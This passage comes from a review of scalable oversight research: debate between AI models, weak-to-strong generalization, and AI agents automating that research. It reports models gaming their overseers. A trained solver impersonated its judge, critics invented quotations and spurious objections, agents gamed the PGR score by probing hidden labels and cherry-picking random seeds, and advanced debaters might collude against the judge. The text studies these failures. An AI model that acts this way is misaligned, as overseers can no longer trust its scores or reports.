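| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 |
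| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat it.

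Elasky and colleagues think debate helps if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and if the judge checks the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself 82 per cent of the time in consultancies but only 31 per cent of the time in debates. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

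The size of the gain also depends on how well the judge does without a critic. For the first pairing in the table, a simpler prompt improved the judge's verdicts in consultancies and reduced the gain to 7.3 points. The researchers also gave the original transcripts to a judge as strong as the debaters. It scored 80.5 in consultancies, compared with 69.2 for the weaker judge, but about the same in debates (83.7 compared with 83.3). The gain shrank to 3.3 points because the stronger judge needed less help.

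Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and this opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Replacing the critic with a second adviser did not produce the same benefit on the programming problems, so the extra computation alone does not explain it.

### Judges who already have an opinion

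Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe what they wanted to hear regardless of what the debaters said. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded judges' opinions before the debates. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

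The study had 507 human participants across five versions of the experiment, which included a single adviser and group discussion. Roughly half began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a wrong one. Each person chose a statement, read the arguments and chose again. Language models did the same without any instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
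|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

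The human result is encouraging but modest. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 92 people, whose initial accuracy was below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some of the improvement may come from people who guessed wrong at first and would have done better on a second guess even without the debate. After the debate, they were right nine percentage points more often than people with a single adviser, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size. In another version, people who read a debate and then answered a question about a related subtopic were right 58.4 per cent of the time. This is not significantly better than guessing, so there is little evidence that the corrections carry over to related questions.

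The title overgeneralises the models' results, since debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell with debate, but the fall was not statistically significant. Its accuracy also fell with a single adviser, from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent, so the problem may be its response to persuasive text in general. The larger models probably already had many of the facts, so debate could add little.

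To create wrong opinions, the researchers instructed models to hold either a correct or an incorrect general belief. Debate then significantly improved GPT-4o by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10. But GPT-5.2 judges with an incorrect belief got worse, falling from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if they saw strong reasons, so part of the result may reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

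Combining human judges' verdicts after the debate, with more weight given to confident judges, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after.

### Training on debates

These experiments tested debate as a way to judge finished answers, while Kenton and colleagues used it for training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge scored each solution alone. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, and the judge read each solution with its critique. The judge voted eight times, so if six votes accepted a solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

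The baseline showed ordinary overoptimization, with the reward still rising after accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and began to fall. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60 per cent of the way through training almost every solution contained them. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that figure and the baseline's peak. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

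The result depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they could stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think training on debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. They also describe a concurrent study in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

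Extra rounds helped only when the judge was weak. With the ordinary judge, letting the solver answer the critique did not help. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Critics began to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often accepted their claims. When the solver could reply, the judge focused more on the mathematics, and accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary judge with a single critique. This is roughly what the theory would suggest, since further rounds are useful when the judge cannot yet check the disputed claim.

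### When the debaters outgrow the judge

A judge can be too weak for debate to help. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had weaker models judge expert-level questions on which two stronger models disagreed. The judges were right 49.2 per cent of the time after a standard debate, and 62.1 per cent of the time when the stronger models could change their answers and worked together to find the source of their disagreement. Working together assumes that both stronger models are trying to find the truth, whereas debate is supposed to work even if one of them is not.

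In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how oversight changes with the size of the capability gap. They used Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, to measure models' general ability and their skill in four oversight games. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 10 games in 11. In debates over TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, general ability made little difference in either role.

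Engels and colleagues then modelled a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which in turn oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. For a total gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps, they estimated these success rates:

| Oversight game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden killer | 13.5% |
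| Finding a backdoor planted in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulated war game | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. Debate's lead also overstates its advantage, because a judge who guesses between two answers will be right half the time. The estimates assume that the debaters oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

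## Weak supervisors in place of correct labels

Debate is meant to help a weak judge reach better verdicts. Another approach trains a strong model directly on a weak supervisor's verdicts and relies on the strong model's existing knowledge to correct some of the supervisor's mistakes. Unlike in most distillation, the student is more capable than its supervisor. If the student also becomes more accurate than its supervisor, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

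If AI systems become more capable than people, human labels will be weak, and nobody will have correct labels to compare them with. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying this problem by replacing the human supervisor with a small language model and the superhuman system with a large one, on tasks whose answers are known.

### Performance gap recovered

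The experiment needs three models. The supervisor is a small model trained on correct labels. The student is a large model trained on the supervisor's labels. The ceiling is the same large model trained on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 70 per cent and the ceiling 80 per cent, the PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

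The PGR is unstable when its denominator, the difference between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling, is small. A test with 1,000 questions typically measures a model's accuracy with an error of about 1.5 points. An error of that size in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.075 if the supervisor and ceiling differ by 20 points, and by 0.75 if they differ by 2 points.

In one mathematics experiment from *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the supervisor scored 11.4 per cent and the ceiling 19.6 per cent. Students trained with variants of the same method scored between 12.0 and 21.8 per cent, giving PGRs of 7 to 127 per cent. A PGR above 100 per cent shows that the ceiling is not a true upper limit. If the supervisor scores higher than the ceiling, the denominator of PGR is negative, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware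 Alignment* (2024) treats the measure as invalid.

PGR can also hide large differences in accuracy. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained the same 14-billion-parameter student on science questions with two different supervisors:

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 46% |
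| Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 45% |

The second student is ten points more accurate but has a slightly lower PGR. Lang and colleagues' method, which uses weak labels only for questions the student probably cannot answer, raised the second student's accuracy by 2.5 points and its PGR from 45 to 71 per cent. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the same gain in accuracy would have added only 9 points of PGR. PGR is therefore safest for comparing methods on the same pair of models and the same task.

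### Ordinary tasks and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. For the language tasks, they trained each supervisor on half of a dataset, had it label the other half and trained the student on those labels. They did much the same with chess puzzles and with the human comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models:

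| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging ethics or sentiment | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Predicting which response people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

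The last task is the closest to real oversight and had the worst results. Burns and colleagues list the reason for this difference as an open question. They also did not train a policy on the resulting reward models, so the 10 per cent measures only how accurately the models predicted preferences.

A change to the training target helped on the language tasks. The student normally learns to match the supervisor's label, but the new target mixes in the student's own verdict, rounded to yes or no:

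target = (1 − α) · supervisor's label + α · student's verdict

Suppose the supervisor gives a 60 per cent probability to "yes", the student leans towards "no", and α is 0.75. The target for "yes" is then 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so training strengthens the student's disagreement. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. With smaller students, whose own verdicts are presumably less reliable, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

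In reward modelling, training the student first on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, raised PGR by 10 to 20 points. Also choosing the best moment to stop training brought PGR to between 30 and 40 per cent, but the researchers needed correct labels to find that moment.

PGR does not compare the student with the same model before training. In chess, training on labels from very weak supervisors made some students worse. Conversely, a large model that could already do the task could have a high PGR even if it learned nothing from the labels.

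Burns and colleagues explain why human supervisors may be less successful than these small models. Future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes, because they learn from human text. The students in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting small models' mistakes, so those mistakes may have been unusually hard to copy.

The other reason is that the students' pretraining data probably included similar tasks, such as science questions on internet forums. Knowledge that no person has will not appear in such text and may be harder to bring out. As a partial check, the researchers used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a model pretrained on unlabeled images. The student still became much more accurate than AlexNet. This suggests that the method does not depend entirely on human answers in the pretraining data, at least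 for images.

### When students correct mistakes and when they copy them

Training rewards the student for reproducing every label, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a large enough student should copy its supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier theories explain why this does not happen by assuming that the student has greater capacity, has stronger or different regularization, or stops training early.

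The experiments by Burns and colleagues suggest that stopping training early is important. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, accuracy on the preference task often rose at first and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the data. This resembles the overoptimization of a reward model. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by 15 points. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, even though they had more capacity to do so.

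How many mistakes a student copies depends on the pattern of its supervisor's mistakes as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose two supervisors are each right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other is always wrong about questions that contain a negation. With enough data, a student of the first supervisor can learn the correct rule, because nothing in the questions predicts the mistakes. A student of the second can learn to answer questions with negations wrongly, and its accuracy may never exceed 80 per cent.

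*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) mathematically analyses students that can represent only some of the patterns in their supervisors' errors. These students inherit only the errors they can represent, so the best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another. Weighting several supervisors by their raw errors can make the relative loss arbitrarily large.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) offers a similar explanation for language models: a student may correct its supervisor when the intended behaviour is a simpler fit to the labels than behaviour that reproduces all the supervisor's mistakes. This would explain why training on the text of the conversations helped, since it may have made the intended distinction easier for the student to find.

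For squared error, a short calculation shows how the student's gain depends on its disagreement with the supervisor. Let y be the correct label, t the supervisor's label and f the student's prediction. Then t − y = (t − f) + (f − y), and squaring both sides and averaging gives:

supervisor's error = misfit + student's error + 2 · average[(t − f)(f − y)]

The misfit is the average of (t − f)², which measures how far the student differs from its labels. If the last term is zero, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the misfit. For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is 0.12.

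Developers can measure the misfit without correct labels, but not the last term, which depends on y. The misfit is also positive when a student departs at random from perfectly correct labels, which only makes the student worse. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) adds that theories based on misfit often assume the student can represent the true rule, without explaining why a larger student is usually needed.

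The student's prior knowledge appears to be essential. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 471 checkpoints from the pretraining of two language models with about 7 billion parameters each. They trained a simple classifier on top of each frozen checkpoint to predict which responses were more helpful or harmless, using labels from a supervisor model with about 1 billion parameters. The earliest checkpoints failed to beat the supervisor. Later checkpoints beat it, and accuracy then levelled off.

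Yao and colleagues also found that a checkpoint's success correlated strongly with how well a linear classifier could predict the correct answer from the checkpoint's internal activity (R² of about 0.90 in one setting). This is unsurprising, because both measurements train a linear classifier on the same frozen model and differ mainly in the labels.

Prior knowledge cannot help when the supervisor wants something the student has no reason to expect. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method that relies only on the model's existing concepts, without outside labels. The method did no better than guessing when the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. In another task, where models were far better than people, five human annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but only 60 per cent accurate on the test questions. Training a student on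 such labels could be risky, because consistent mistakes may be easy to learn.

The student can also rely on the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that train or prompt models without reliable labels for the hard cases. All of them did worse when the data contained a prominent feature unrelated to truth, and combining several predictors only partly helped. The paper concludes that earlier tests may have overstated how well such methods work because they used idealized datasets.

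Results also worsen when the supervisor labels data unlike the data it trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that the student sometimes ended up worse than its supervisor. This is a serious limitation for oversight because people would most need the method on tasks unlike those they can judge reliably.

### An automated search for better methods

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had nearly closed the gap on one task, predicting which of two chat responses people preferred. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

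Nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, loosely described starting idea, and could read the others' findings and code. The agents had no direct access to the correct labels for the training or test data, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. After 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000, the best PGR was 0.97.

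One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats each weak label as evidence and applies Bayes' rule:

1. Before any training, the method asks the strong model which response is better, using several prompts and both orders of the responses. The answers give a prior probability for each response.
2. It estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each pair. The estimate depends on the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average opinion, how stable that opinion is across prompts and whether the two models agree. The method chooses the estimates that make the observed weak labels most probable, so it needs no correct labels.
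3. It combines the prior with the weak label to get a posterior probability, and trains the student on that probability.
4. It uses the trained student's predictions to estimate the supervisor's reliability again, then recalculates the posteriors. It runs two such rounds.

Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80 per cent chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. The method estimates that, on pairs like this, the supervisor chooses B 70 per cent of the time when B is better and 40 per cent of the time when A is. The posterior probability for A is:

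(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.70

The student therefore trains on a 70 per cent probability for A, even though the weak label was B. If the supervisor were right 95 per cent of the time on such pairs, the probability for A would fall to 17 per cent. The method works only if the strong model's initial predictions are informative.

The researchers then tested two of the agents' best methods on mathematics and code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much poorer for code.

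The researchers also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. It improved the result by 0.5 points, within the noise. The technical report identifies the method tested as the one that had scored 0.78, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective. The researchers suspect they drew out the larger model's opinions poorly, since they asked only for an immediate choice between A and B. The trial therefore does not show whether the better methods would work at that scale.

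### When agents optimize the measure itself

PGR was supposed to measure how much is lost by using a proxy for correct labels. Once the agents began to optimize it, PGR became a proxy too, and they found several ways to raise it without improving weak supervision:

| Task | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Chose the most common answer to each problem, which was often correct |
| Code | Worked out which model had written each solution, and which models' solutions were more often right |
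| Code | Ran the programs against tests instead of predicting whether they were correct |
| Any yes-or-no task | Changed one prediction at a time and used the change in PGR to work out the correct label |
| Any task | Trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next one |

The fourth trick works because an agent can infer individual labels from a precise score. On a test with 1,000 questions and a 20-point difference between supervisor and ceiling, correcting one answer raises the PGR by 0.005, so an agent that sees this increase knows the label. The agents used the trick on the five test examples they were least certain about.

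Choosing among random seeds is best-of-n selection with PGR as the score. If chance makes a method's PGR vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 100 independent runs will score about 0.075 above the average. A gain of that size could explain only a small part of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97, and the score of 0.94 on mathematics is further evidence that the best method is useful. But the agents could try far more ideas than the two researchers could in a week, so the difference in final scores partly reflects the number of attempts.

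Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks. They chose the chat task for the main search because it was harder to exploit. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. Limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. The researchers acknowledge that, with unlimited submissions, the test set was "essentially" a validation set, meaning data used to choose a method rather than to judge it. A separate set of unfamiliar questions did not expose the shortcuts in mathematics and code, because the same patterns held in those questions too.

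The agents' search also depended on correct labels, even though the agents never saw them directly. The server used them to calculate every PGR, and the agents used these scores to decide which methods to keep. Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against correct labels many times, but they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. People supervising a superhuman system would have no such labels to guide the search.

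Other automated research has run into similar problems. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post from Arcadia Impact, describes groups of four to six Claude agents that worked for about 16 hours on each task. One agent decided that the hidden test's score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions, hoping for a lucky result. In the most successful run, the agents reached the top of the scale almost immediately. Since their official score could not rise any further, they designed their own harder tests and used those to improve their work.

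Bowkis and colleagues expect that in the early stages of automated safety research, people will still have to judge whether agents have improved a system or only its score. They warn that if agents are trained to win human approval, the remaining errors would mostly be those reviewers are least likely to notice. In a follow-up from August 2026, Anthropic had agents work on ten alignment failures that objective benchmarks can measure. The company rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability, and checked the best ones on separate benchmarks, in behavioural audits and on larger models.
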